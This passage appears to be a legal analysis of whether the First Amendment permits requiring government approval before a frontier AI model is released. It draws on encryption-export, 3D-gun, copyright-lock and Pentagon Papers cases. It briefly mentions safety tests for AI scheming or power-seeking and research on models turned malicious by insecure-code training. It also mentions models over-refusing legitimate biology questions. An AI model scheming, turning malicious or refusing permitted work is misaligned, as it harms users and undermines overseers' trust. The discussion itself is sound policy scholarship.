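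Neither side got a lasting precedent from Karn's case. In *Karn v. US Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the trial court in an unpublished judgment that lawyers may not cite as precedent. New rules in January 2000 made publicly available encryption code effectively free to export, and Karn let the case end as moot. In his account, *The Applied Cryptography Case*, he writes that he got everything he wanted "for all practical purposes".

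### The opinion that the Ninth Circuit withdrew

At the end of 1996, President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, and Patel struck them down in 1997. The government appealed, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against it two to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher applied both Lakewood and Freedman to software, so an AI developer challenging an approval requirement would want a court to follow her opinion.

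Commerce officials could refuse a licence if an export was not "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". Fletcher thought this was little better than no standard at all. She found it harder to decide whether the rules had a close enough nexus to expression. She relied on evidence from cryptographers, who said they used source code to explain methods to one another precisely, much as economists use graphs. Snuffle was a good example, since it filled fewer than four printed pages and lacked a component it needed to encrypt anything.

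The government replied that source code can also control a computer, and that the rules were aimed only at this function. Fletcher rejected the idea that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" removes constitutional protection. She pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not allow the government to license speech. She also rejected a comparison with building permits, because the export rules expressly covered source code and repeatedly brought cryptographers before the same officials. A National Research Council report had found that software vendors were not voicing their complaints because they depended on the export regulators. An AI developer would benefit from similar evidence about its own industry.

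The procedure also violated the first two Freedman safeguards. Officials had to decide within 90 days or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. Internal appeals only had to finish "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the final decision. Because of these defects, Fletcher did not decide whether the third safeguard applied.

Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, accepted that academics such as Bernstein sometimes use source code to express ideas. But he thought most people wanted encryption code to hide their messages, not to read it, so he considered exporting it conduct not commonly associated with expression. He also noted that the rules covered encryption hardware. He would have limited Bernstein to arguing that the rules were invalid as applied to his own work.

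Nelson's emphasis on ordinary use might help some AI developers, because most people who use a hosted language model want to read what it writes. Published weights are more like the encryption code he described, since people download them to run them.

The opinion is of limited use for weights because Fletcher stressed that much software is not expressive and took no position on object code, the zeros and ones that a computer executes directly. Mark and Scher read the decision as holding that object code is not protected speech, but a footnote leaves the question open, partly because the record contained no evidence that cryptographers used object code expressively. A developer could try to supply such evidence for weights, for example by showing that researchers publish them so others can study how a model works. The developer would still have to answer Rozenshtein's point that an object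 does not become speech because people learn from examining it.

The government also asked the court to limit the relief to source code. Fletcher refused, because the regulations dealt with all encryption software together and the judges would have had to rewrite them line by line. An AI rule that covered weights, hosted access and research papers in the same definitions could be just as hard to strike down only in part.

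Bernstein's victory lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government then changed the rules again. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court returned the case to Patel in April 2000, and in 2003 she ruled that Bernstein lacked standing to challenge the looser rules. The 1999 opinion is therefore not binding precedent, though judges may still find it persuasive.

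An older Ninth Circuit decision, United States v. Edler Industries (1978), remained in force, and it favours the government. The case concerned the unlicensed export of information about a tape-wrapping technique with uses in missile parts. The court interpreted the arms rules to cover only data significantly and directly related to listed weapons. If the data also had peaceful uses, the rules applied only if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended a prohibited use. The court held that the rules, read this narrowly, were not a prior restraint. Patel doubted that Edler was still sound after later Supreme Court rulings on licensing, but she considered herself bound by it.

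### What Junger settled

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were subject to the export rules. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code without a licence, but would need one for an electronic version if it contained controlled software. The trial judge ruled against him, finding that encryption code was too functional for First Amendment protection and that Junger could not bring a facial challenge.

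The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He said courts should consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. He cited O'Brien and added that the government must show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural".

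The government changed the export rules after oral argument, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether they were valid. Martin asked the trial judge to consider first whether Junger could bring a facial challenge to the new version. The decision therefore settled that the First Amendment protects source code in the Sixth Circuit, but not whether an export licence for it is a prior restraint. The court's reasoning also applies poorly to model weights, because no community of engineers reads them the way musicians read a score.

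### Gun files

In 2013 the State Department used the same arms export rules against Defense Distributed, a Texas company that had posted files for making a pistol on a 3D printer. As with model weights, people mainly want the files for use in a machine, and nobody can recall them once others have copied them.

The company asked for a preliminary injunction so that it could post its files while the case continued. The Fifth Circuit refused in Defense Distributed v. U.S. Department of State (2016), without deciding whether the licensing rule violated the First Amendment. The majority reasoned that waiting would harm the company only temporarily, while an injunction would do permanent damage if the government eventually won, because files published in the meantime would stay online. Judge Edith Jones, dissenting, considered the rule an unconstitutional prior restraint.

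Courts normally treat even a temporary prior restraint on speech as a serious injury, but the majority counted the permanence of publication in favour of the restraint. A government defending an approval requirement for open weights could make the same argument, and it might keep a model off the internet for years without winning on the constitutional question.

In 2020 the government moved control of many such files to the Commerce Department, which requires a licence to post certain files ready for use in a printer. States challenged the transfer, and in 2021 the Ninth Circuit let it go ahead because Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision. That ruling also left the speech question undecided.

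### Copyright locks and the exemption process

The plaintiffs in Green v. Department of Justice argued expressly that a permission process for using technology was a licensing scheme for speech. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which created the process, bans breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works and supplying tools for breaking them. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress exempts some uses from the ban on breaking locks. The 2021 exemptions, for example, let documentary makers break a lock to use short film clips in certain circumstances.

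Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, wanted to look for security flaws in locked devices. Andrew Huang wanted to sell a device that would let people save and edit video streams. Both had asked for exemptions. Huang got none in 2015, and Green thought his was too narrow.

The D.C. Circuit first considered the law as it applied to Green's and Huang's own plans. In 2022 it held that the two bans targeted breaking locks and supplying the tools to do so, not the expressive content of computer code. It applied intermediate scrutiny and said the law easily survived. Huang's device would have defeated almost every system that protects streamed video. Green had by then received a broader exemption and no longer challenged the ban on breaking locks.

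In a reply brief for the facial challenge that followed, EFF (2024), a digital rights group on the plaintiffs' side, argued that the exemption process had "all of the characteristics of a speech-licensing regime". The plaintiffs said Congress had turned the Librarian into a censor with broad discretion to favour some messages and speakers.

In *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2024), the D.C. Circuit rejected both facial challenges. It held that the exemption process "is not a speech-licensing scheme", in a passage that the law firm Finnegan quotes. The court found that the law did not regulate speech directly and lacked the close nexus to expression that *Lakewood* requires. The Association of American Publishers, which supported the government in the case, highlights the court's comparison of the ban to an ordinary law against trespass.

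The court thus accepted that Lakewood can apply to rules about technology but found that this law lacked the nexus to expression that Lakewood requires. The trial judge had reasoned instead that the plaintiffs had not alleged that officials decided on exemptions based on what people wanted to say. That reason is hard to reconcile with Lakewood, which allows a facial challenge because such bias is difficult to prove.

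A government lawyer would use Green to argue that an AI model is a tool and that a safety law regulates supplying it. The D.C. Circuit compared selling technology that breaks digital locks to selling lock picks to people who break into bookshops. On that comparison, selling the technology has no more to do with expression than selling the lock picks does, even if the burglar wants to read the books.

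But the ban covered many things unrelated to expression, including breaking locks on software in cars, household appliances and medical devices. An approval requirement for frontier models would mostly cover systems that people use to read and write. Breaking a lock is further removed from expression, because the person must still use the unlocked material to say something.

The Librarian's job also differs from that of an official who approves individual models, because the Librarian writes rules for whole categories of use and anyone who fits a category can go ahead without applying. The court suggested that these exemptions might deter less speech than ordinary copyright law, under which a film-maker often learns only at trial whether a use was fair. Under an approval requirement, an official would examine and rule on one company's product. That difference should matter to a court concerned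 about favouritism, although the nexus ruling does not depend on it.

### Trading advice and software

Financial regulators require some people to register before they give advice. Christopher Lowe lost his registration as an investment adviser after criminal convictions but went on publishing newsletters about shares. In Lowe v. SEC (1985), the Supreme Court let him continue because the statute exempted genuine financial publications. Justice White, joined by two colleagues, would have decided the constitutional question. He thought the government could license someone who exercises judgement for a particular client, but that a person who offers the same advice to the general public is publishing.

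A federal trial judge in Washington, D.C. relied on White's distinction in Taucher v. Born (1999). The plaintiffs sold books, newsletters and software about trading commodity futures and did not advise customers individually. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) said they had to register as trading advisers. The judge held that requiring them to register was an unconstitutional prior restraint, as applied to them, even though officials did not have to approve each publication. The decision suggests that registration clauses like the FRONTIER Act's could be open to the same challenge. Unlike commodities law, however, that clause does not expressly let an official refuse registration because of past misconduct.

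The Second Circuit ruled for the regulator in CFTC v. Vartuli (2000). The defendants sold a program called Recurrence that signaled when to buy and sell currency futures, and they urged customers to obey every signal without using their own judgement. The court treated the signals like commands to a machine. Because customers were not supposed to think about them, the sellers could not use the First Amendment to avoid registering.

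Vartuli would help a government that wanted to regulate AI agents. An agent that operates other software, with nobody reading its output, is more like Recurrence than a newsletter. The decision would help less with chatbots, because users usually read a chatbot's answer and decide what to do about it. The same frontier model can be used as an agent or a chatbot, so the result could depend on which use the law covered. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), a case about a program for unlocking DVDs, the Second Circuit made clear that computer code can be speech but applied intermediate scrutiny to a restriction on what the code does.

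White's distinction is hard to apply to hosted models. A chatbot gives each user a different answer, often about personal circumstances, as an adviser does. But the developer would need approval before offering the model to the public, when it does not yet know who will use it or what they will ask.

### Medicines and health claims

Mark and Scher offer drug approval as a model for AI. A new medicine goes through laboratory work, trials in people and review by the Food and Drug Administration, which keeps watching for problems after approval. They suggest that AI developers could similarly work with a regulator at each stage.

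Courts do not treat drug approval as speech licensing, because a drug affects the body in the same way whatever anyone says about it. Selling drugs is conduct, and people rarely take them to receive an idea, so drug approval laws, like building codes, lack the nexus to expression that Lakewood requires.

The First Amendment protects what a company says about its medicines. In Thompson v. Western States Medical Center (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on advertising compounded drugs, which pharmacists mix for individual patients. The Court also accepted that the government has an important interest in its approval system for new drugs. The line between a product and speech about it is hard to draw for a language model, because much of what the model does is produce text.

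Health claims on food supplements are a closer comparison because the FDA approves the words themselves. Manufacturers needed permission before stating on a label that a nutrient reduced the risk of a disease, and the process could take 540 days. The Second Circuit upheld this requirement in Nutritional Health Alliance v. Shalala (1998). The court treated the labels as commercial speech, which receives less protection, and accepted that the agency needed time to study the scientific evidence before consumers relied on a claim.

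The period is more than seven times the 74 days the Supreme Court allowed for customs seizures. A government could cite the ruling to show that courts tolerate long delays when the scientific question is difficult. But most of a model's answers are not advertisements, so the ruling would more naturally support a law requiring approval of a company's claims that its model is safe.

### Which cases are closest, and where do they bind?

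The table ranks the cases by how closely the rule in each resembles a requirement that an official approve a model before release. The encryption cases share first place because they concerned nearly identical rules.

| Closeness | Case | What needed permission or registration | How the court decided | Authority today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bernstein (1996 and 1999) | Exporting encryption source code, including by posting it online | Freedman and Lakewood; rules invalid | Not binding; the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion |
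| 1 | Karn (1996) | Exporting encryption source code on a diskette | O'Brien; rule valid | Not binding on other judges |
| 1 | Junger (2000) | Posting encryption source code online | Source code protected; validity of the licence left open | Binding in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee |
| 2 | Defense Distributed (2016) | Posting files for printing guns | Injunction refused; speech question left open | Binding in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, but only on the injunction |
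| 3 | Green (2022 and 2024) | Breaking copyright locks outside the exempt categories | Intermediate scrutiny as applied; no Lakewood nexus | Binding on federal courts in Washington, D.C. |
| 4 | Taucher (1999) | Selling general trading advice and software | Prior restraint; registration rule invalid as applied | Not binding on other judges |
| 4 | Vartuli (2000) | Selling software whose signals customers were to obey | Signals treated as commands; registration rule valid | Binding in Connecticut, New York and Vermont |
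| 5 | Lowe (1985) | Publishing investment newsletters after losing registration | Statute did not apply; no constitutional ruling | Binding nationally on the meaning of the statute |
| 6 | Nutritional Health Alliance (1998) | Making health claims on supplement labels | Commercial speech; approval process valid | Binding in Connecticut, New York and Vermont |

The choice of court could therefore affect the result. A developer suing in California could cite Bernstein as persuasive reasoning, but the government would answer with Edler. In Ohio, the developer could rely on Junger to protect source code but would still have to argue that the protection extends to model weights. Challenges to final emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would go to the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., where Green is binding. The developer would have to persuade the judge that releasing a language model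 is more closely tied to expression than breaking a digital lock is.

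## Does testing for dangerous capabilities depend on content, and does that settle which test applies?

Judge Patel rejected the government's argument that *Freedman* did not apply to its encryption rules because they were content-neutral. Six years later, in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted much the same argument for permits for events in public parks. A government defending an AI approval requirement would want the same treatment as the park authority, and its chances depend largely on what its testers look for.

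### The Chicago park permits

The Chicago Park District required a permit for any event of more than fifty people and for amplified sound. It had 14 days to decide, and could take another 14 if it told the applicant in writing. It could refuse only on listed grounds, such as an incomplete form, unpaid damage from an earlier event, a prior booking, or "an unreasonable danger to the health or safety" of park users, staff or the public. It had to explain each refusal in writing. The applicant then had seven days to appeal to the general superintendent, who had seven days to act. After that, the applicant could go to a state court.

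The Park District had granted some permits for rallies in favour of legalising marijuana and denied others. The organisers argued that the District had to go to court every time it refused a permit, as Maryland's censors did after Freedman, and that the ordinance had to set a deadline for the judge's ruling. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected both arguments because none of the grounds for refusal concerned what a speaker might say. Picnickers and soccer players needed permits just as marchers did.

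Scalia still required even a neutral permit law to contain adequate standards to guide the official and to allow effective review by a court, because an official with too much discretion may favour the speech he likes. The ordinance met both requirements. The organisers objected that the Park District "may" refuse a defective application but need not, so it could waive the rules for its friends. Scalia answered that courts could deal with a pattern of favouritism if one appeared.

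An "unreasonable risk" standard for AI models looks somewhat more likely to survive a challenge under Thomas than under Lakewood and Shuttlesworth. In Thomas, the U.S. Supreme Court called the park's grounds for denying a permit "reasonably specific and objective," even though one of them was unreasonable danger. But park officials have seen many events and know roughly what a dangerous one looks like, while an AI agency would have much less experience. The ruling also concerned government land, where two groups cannot use the same field at once, whereas releasing one model does not prevent the release of another.

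### Three levels of procedure

Thomas leaves courts with three main levels of protection for people who object to a testing or permit law:

- Full Freedman applies when an official must approve the content of speech. The official has to go to court and prove the case for a ban.
- Thomas applies to content-neutral permits that are closely tied to expression. The law needs definite standards and court review, but the applicant can be the one who has to sue. The law must also serve a significant interest, fit it reasonably well and leave people other ways to communicate.
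- O'Brien alone, the test for laws that burden speech incidentally, applies to content-neutral laws that require no permission, or whose permits have no close tie to expression.

The Dallas licences for adult businesses fall between the full Freedman safeguards and the Thomas standard. In a footnote in Thomas, Scalia distinguished the Dallas case because the city had targeted businesses that sold sexually explicit speech. A content-based ban without a permit requirement faces strict scrutiny, and there is no licensing procedure to examine.

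### Mark and Scher's argument

Mark and Scher give the fullest argument that AI approval rules could avoid some of the safeguards Freedman requires. They distinguish a classic prior restraint, in which the government forbids particular speech, from an administrative one, in which a speaker needs permission. Enforcing secrecy on AI research could be a classic prior restraint, while requiring approval before a developer publishes weights or sells API access would be an administrative one. They think such an approval requirement is lawful if the statute sets clear standards, requires quick decisions, provides for court review, and makes the government justify a refusal.

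They then suggest that even those safeguards may be unnecessary. They argue that Western safety tests look for dangerous conduct, such as a model scheming or seeking power, and do not try to censor what it says. Their example of real censorship is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that changes the subject when a user raises the Tiananmen Square protests. Mark and Scher conclude that if the tests are content-neutral and regulate only the time, place and manner of speech, the government can do without the procedural safeguards. That overstates Thomas, which removed the government's duty to sue but kept the need for standards and court review. It is also odd to describe a refusal to let anyone use a model as a rule about time, place or manner.

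Mark and Scher take two objections seriously. First, models act almost entirely by producing text, which a person reads or software turns into an action, so a limit on a model's conduct is hard to separate from a limit on its speech. Second, training a model to pass one test can change what it says about other things. Researchers have found that models trained to write insecure code sometimes become malicious in conversations unrelated to code, and that safety training can make political bias worse. Mark and Scher expect a better understanding of models to reduce these side effects. Until then, a developer could cite the side effects as evidence that a mandate aimed at weapons also changes political answers.

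Their position on biological weapons is less consistent. They first say that stopping a model from giving bioweapon instructions is more like banning conduct than banning speech. Later they accept that the instructions are speech, that screening for them will probably be content-based, and that the rule would face strict scrutiny. They still think it could survive, citing Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar (2015), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money and said that a narrowly tailored law need not be perfectly tailored. They advise regulators to specify which information is dangerous, starting from the safety policies OpenAI and Anthropic already publish.

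Mark and Scher rely on Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010) to show the strength of the government's interest. An American group wanted to teach two designated terrorist organisations about law and the peaceful settlement of disputes. The Court upheld a ban on such help without requiring proof that either organisation was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that a future danger can give the government a compelling interest, and that biological weapons fit the precedent better than the more abstract fear of losing control of an AI.

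But Holder weakens their argument about conduct. The government had asked for intermediate scrutiny, arguing that the statute mostly regulated conduct, namely support for terrorists. The Court applied a more demanding standard because the plaintiffs would have broken the law by communicating a message, and whether they could speak to the terrorist organisations depended on what they said. A developer would use the same reasoning against a rule on what a model can teach.

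Mark did most of the work on the project. Mark's September 2025 summary, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, calls it "a starting point for future work" on a subject outside the supervising team's expertise.

### When does reading make a law content-based?

In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed an Arizona town's sign rules, which a small church had challenged. The church met in borrowed buildings and put up 15 to 20 signs each weekend to tell people where to go. Gilbert allowed an "ideological" sign to cover 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely. A sign directing people to the church's service could cover only six square feet, go up no more than 12 hours before the service, and stay up no more than an hour after it. The lower courts thought the rules were content-neutral because the town had nothing against the church's message.

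Under Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion, courts look first at a law's wording. A law that distinguishes between messages or topics on its face is content-based, even if the government's reason for it is innocent, because later officials may use it against speech they dislike. This is true even if the law treats all opinions equally. For example, a ban on using loudspeaker vans for political speech would be content-based even if it applied to every party. A law with neutral wording is also content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to what the speech says.

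Alliance Defending Freedom, whose lawyers represented the church in Reed, notes in a summary that the decision also covers laws that define speech by its "function or purpose". Read broadly, that phrase would cover almost any capability test, since a test for instructions that help someone build a weapon defines text by its function.

Seven years later, in City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising (2022), the Court narrowed this. Austin let businesses convert signs on their own premises to digital displays, but not signs advertising something elsewhere. As SCOTUSblog reported, the Fifth Circuit found the rule content-based because someone had to read a sign to know which kind it was. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for five justices, called that "too extreme an interpretation of this Court's precedent". Under Austin's rule, a sign's message mattered only because it showed where the advertised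 thing was. She added that a classification by function is not always content-based, though a legislature cannot use function as a proxy for subject matter. H2O's *Note on City of Austin v. Reagan Nat'l Advertising*, from an open legal casebook, says lawyers widely saw the decision as a retreat from the most extreme reading of Reed.

Whether an AI test is content-based therefore depends on what the examiner is looking for in the model's output, and reading that output is not enough by itself to make the test content-based.

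### Intermediate scrutiny in 2025

In 2025, the Supreme Court twice applied intermediate scrutiny to laws with heavy effects on speech. One of those cases, TikTok v. Garland, concerned a law that would effectively close a service with more than 170 million American users unless its Chinese owner gave up control. A Hoover Institution podcast on the earlier appeals court ruling distinguishes Congress's worry that China might collect data about American users from its worry that China might influence what TikTok showed them. Only the second worry concerns content. The Supreme Court relied on the first, finding that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone, so the second did not trigger strict scrutiny.

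The government could try to defend an AI law the same way. If Congress required approval both because models might break into computers by themselves and because they might explain how to make weapons, the government would argue that Congress would have passed the law for the first reason alone. That argument is weaker if the statute makes failing the weapons test a separate ground for refusal, because the agency could then block a model that had passed every hacking test. The Court also stressed that its TikTok ruling was narrow.

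In the other case, Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that required websites to check that visitors were adults if more than a third of the site's material was sexual and harmful to minors. According to *Screening Speech*, an article in a University of North Carolina law journal, the challengers argued that the checks would deter adults from reading lawful material, partly because they would fear for their privacy. Three justices would have applied strict scrutiny because the law depended on content.

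Benesch's *Supreme Court 2025* (2026), a law firm's review, takes the TikTok and Texas rulings to show that content-neutral rules with incidental effects on speech are likely to survive. That describes the TikTok ruling better. The Texas law selected websites by their content, and the majority applied intermediate scrutiny because minors have no right to see the material. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Carding the Internet Still Isn't Constitutional* stresses that this reasoning applies only "where the speech in question is unprotected". Helping a particular person commit a crime can be unprotected, but accurate information about microbes is generally protected, even though a criminal could use it.

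Neither case involved a licence to speak. Texas websites checked ages themselves and did not need an official's consent to publish. In TikTok, the President had to determine that a sale had ended foreign control, but this kind of approval concerned who owned the company, not what anyone could post. The Court applied neither Freedman nor Lakewood. The two rulings help a government defend the purpose of a testing law, but offer almost no guidance on how an official may decide applications.

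### Three tests

Suppose an agency must approve a frontier model before release, and a court finds the requirement tied closely enough to expression for Lakewood to apply. The agency might use any of the following tests.

#### Finding and exploiting software flaws

The examiners connect the model to a network of test computers with known flaws and tell it to break in. A program then checks whether the model has retrieved a hidden file. Nobody needs to read what the model wrote, except perhaps to check for cheating, and its opinions and explanations do not affect the score.

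A court would probably find this test content-neutral, so Thomas would apply. The code the model writes to break in may be speech under Junger, but Junger also requires courts to consider what code does, and here the harm occurs when a computer runs the code. A rule on what a model can do to other machines also resembles a rule on a product's design. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* notes that content-neutral laws on platforms' design features may get more lenient scrutiny.

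If the law required the developer to run the test but let it release the model whatever the result, release would not depend on permission, and O'Brien alone would probably govern the duty to test. The answer could change if the examiners also graded how well the model explained a flaw to a human reader. They would then be testing what it can teach, even though the subject was still computer security.

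#### Written instructions for a pathogen

In these tests, examiners ask the model how to obtain, grow and spread a dangerous microbe, and biologists grade the answers for accuracy and completeness. The biologists must examine what the answers say, because a correct answer may keep the model off the market, while a wrong one passes. The result would still depend on what the text said if another AI system did the grading.

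The government would cite Austin to argue that the biologists read the model's answers only to establish whether it has a dangerous ability. But an inspector in Austin needed to know only where the advertised business was, not whether the advertisement was true or useful. The biologists' grade depends on exactly what the model communicates, as the result in Holder depended on what the group wanted to teach.

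The agency could instead run a trial in which volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks, some with the model's help and some without it. It could then compare their success rates without reading any answers. The trial would probably measure danger better, and it would make the rule look neutral on its face. But the other difficulty from Reed would remain, because the government fears what people will learn by reading the model's answers. In McCullen v. Coakley (2014), the Supreme Court said that a law is not content-neutral if it is concerned with the direct impact of speech on its audience.

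AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* makes a related point about lawsuits, using Snyder v. Phelps, in which protesters picketed a soldier's funeral with anti-gay signs. The ban on deliberately inflicting emotional distress does not mention any topic, but the Court protected the protesters because a jury could not have found them liable without considering what the signs said.

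If releasing a model is speech, the pathogen test would therefore most likely trigger both strict scrutiny and full Freedman. Salib sees this as a serious practical problem, because safety laws have to limit what AI systems "say", and he avoids it by denying that the outputs are protected. A court that accepted his view, or the Lawfare defence of SB 1047, might apply only O'Brien or Thomas. The government could still win under strict scrutiny, because preventing a biological attack is an extremely strong interest, but full Freedman would require it to take each refusal to court.

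An exception for publicly available information, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would help the government show that its law was no broader than necessary. It would also make the test more dependent on content, because examiners would have to compare each answer with the published literature.

#### Political slant

The examiners could also question the model about elections, immigration or national leaders and score the answers for bias, which would require them to read the opinions themselves. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on what users may post, has published research of this type. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that widely used models from five companies were significantly less likely to criticise political regimes that restrict free expression. The Board cannot keep a model off the market. A government agency could publish the same kind of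 research without licensing anyone, but the Constitution would almost certainly stop the agency from requiring a good score for release.

That would be a rule based on viewpoint, which the Institute for Law & AI calls an especially disfavoured kind of content-based rule. It would need the full Freedman safeguards, but even these would not make it constitutional, because Freedman lets a censor stop speech after proving in court that it is unprotected, and political opinion is protected. Requiring balance would not help either, because an official would still have to decide which answers were balanced. In Moody, the Supreme Court rejected Texas's attempt to justify its platform law as a way to improve the balance of opinion online.

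Few legislatures would openly write a political test into a safety law. But a broader phrase could allow one, such as the "significant erosion of civil liberties" that the Hawley-Blumenthal testing programme would measure. An article in Lawfare on AI constitutions, the documents some companies use to shape how their models behave, predicts that regulators will try to confine models to certain values and perspectives. An agency that required changes to such a document before approving a model could influence the model's political answers without testing them.

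### Neutral tests in the hands of an official

Lakewood would still apply to an approval requirement based on a purely technical test. The newsrack ordinance in that case did not mention the content of any newspaper, but it failed because it gave the mayor no standard to follow. If a court finds a test content-neutral, it applies a lower level of scrutiny and the agency does not have to sue, but the law must still give the agency a standard to follow.

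If the statute let the agency weigh "other relevant circumstances" alongside the result of the computer attack test, the agency could still favour one of two models that had performed equally well. Scalia was willing to wait for a pattern of favouritism in park permits, where an applicant could compare its treatment with that of many other applicants for picnics and rallies. A frontier AI agency might make only a few decisions a year, all about different models, so a developer would struggle to show a pattern.

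Neutral rules can also restrict lawful speech unintentionally. If an agency told a developer to make its model safer against questions about pathogens, the model might start refusing legitimate questions from biology students. Speechmap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, which discusses government pressure on AI companies, argues that "untargeted restriction is not weaker restriction" and is harder to challenge, because legal rules on pressure depend on an intention to affect speech. Lakewood does not require proof of such an intention, so a developer could use it to challenge the agency's power to demand changes if that power was closely enough tied to expression.

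The government's better answer is to deny that tie to expression. That would be easier if the law required approval for any software that can attack computers by itself, including programs that produce no text for people to read. A court might then apply O'Brien alone.

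## Would good procedure be enough to save a licensing law?

An agency that licenses AI models could meet every deadline, take each refusal to court and accept the burden of proof, as Freedman requires, and still lose because it had no lawful ground for refusing the model. In the film cases, the state had such a ground because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. The safeguards limited the harm to lawful films while the state looked for obscene ones. No court has recognised a similar category of unprotected AI models.

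Justice Brennan, who wrote Freedman, pointed out this limit in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Pentagon Papers case. Courts had temporarily stopped two newspapers from publishing the papers while considering the government's claims. Brennan wrote in a footnote that Freedman and similar cases were "not in point", because they concerned obscenity and the First Amendment clearly protected what the newspapers wanted to print. A fair procedure helps a court determine whether speech is protected, but does not remove that protection.

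Officials can still refuse a permit for lawful speech on a content-neutral ground, such as a double booking in a park. A court might accept a failing score on a test of computer attacks as such a ground. A refusal based on what a model can explain to people needs a much stronger justification.

### Speech that is part of a crime

The First Amendment does not protect speech that is integral to a crime. The rule comes from Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co. (1949), in which the Supreme Court let Missouri stop a union from picketing an ice company to force it into an agreement that broke state antitrust law. The First Amendment also would not protect someone who explains to a known terrorist how to make a weapon, intending to help.

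The rule can apply to published instructions too. In Rice v. Paladin Enterprises (1997), the Fourth Circuit let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual that the killer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help murderers, whereas AI developers generally intend not to. A 1999 federal statute similarly makes it a crime to teach people how to make weapons of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the information to serve a violent federal crime or knows that the learner plans one.

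An agency deciding whether to approve a model could not identify such a person, because nobody outside the company would have used the model yet. The developer would learn from a bad test result that somebody might misuse the model, not that a particular customer will. The rule therefore better justifies punishing or blocking particular exchanges than stopping a release.

A legislature could try to define a new unprotected category, such as detailed instructions for weapons that cause mass casualties. The Supreme Court discouraged this approach in United States v. Stevens (2010), when it held that videos of animal cruelty do not lose protection just because their harms might outweigh their value. The government would do better to accept that the instructions are protected speech and argue that it has a good enough reason to restrict them.

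### The Pentagon Papers standard

The Supreme Court heard the Pentagon Papers case on 26 June 1971 and ruled against the government four days later, by six votes to three. All nine justices wrote opinions, and the majority agreed on little except that the government had not met its heavy burden. Lawyers most often quote Justice Stewart's opinion, which Justice White joined, for the condition that publication must "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

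Neither Justice Stewart nor Justice White thought serious harm was enough to justify blocking publication. Stewart believed the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret, and White was confident that publishing the most sensitive ones would do substantial damage, but both voted to let the newspapers publish.

An AI agency could easily show that the damage from a biological attack would be irreparable. It would struggle to show that releasing a model would "surely" cause that damage, or that the damage would be "direct" and "immediate", as Stewart's test also requires. After a release, someone would still have to decide to attack, get useful answers from the model, obtain materials, succeed in the laboratory and spread the pathogen. Immediacy would be easier to show for a model that could break into hospital computers by itself, because it might cause harm on the day of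 its release, but the agency would still have to show that the harm was sure to happen.

Brennan's own test in 1971 was stricter. He would have required proof that publication "must inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea. He would have required it even for temporary orders meant to give judges time to examine the evidence, although Freedman had allowed a brief delay for review. That is a serious problem for a testing mandate, which delays a model's release to find out whether the model is dangerous. But no other justice joined Brennan's opinion, and he was writing about court orders against newspapers, so a judge could decline to extend it to a model.

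White's objection was narrower. He opposed the ban "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization", and no such statute existed in 1971. An AI approval law would supply that authorization, but a court would still have to decide whether it was "appropriately limited".

### The hydrogen bomb article

Eight years later, the government had a statute to rely on. In February 1979 *The Progressive* magazine sent the Department of Energy an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. They replied that a significant portion was secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine decided to print the article unchanged, and the government sued.

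In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren stopped a magazine from publishing the secret passages of an article about the hydrogen bomb. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But he thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. The magazine argued that the information was already public. Warren found that some of it was, but that nobody had published such an accurate and complete account. A regulator could use this reasoning against a model that combines scattered public facts, although the FRONTIER Act's exception for already available information might limit that argument.

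Warren was most troubled by what he called the "disparity of risk". A later court could correct the mistake if he wrongly stopped the article, but if he wrongly allowed it, he might help bring about a nuclear war. By this reasoning, a sufficiently terrible disaster would justify suppressing almost anything unless the government also had to show that the disaster was reasonably likely. The same problem arises when the comparison is applied to AI, including published weights, where it is especially tempting.

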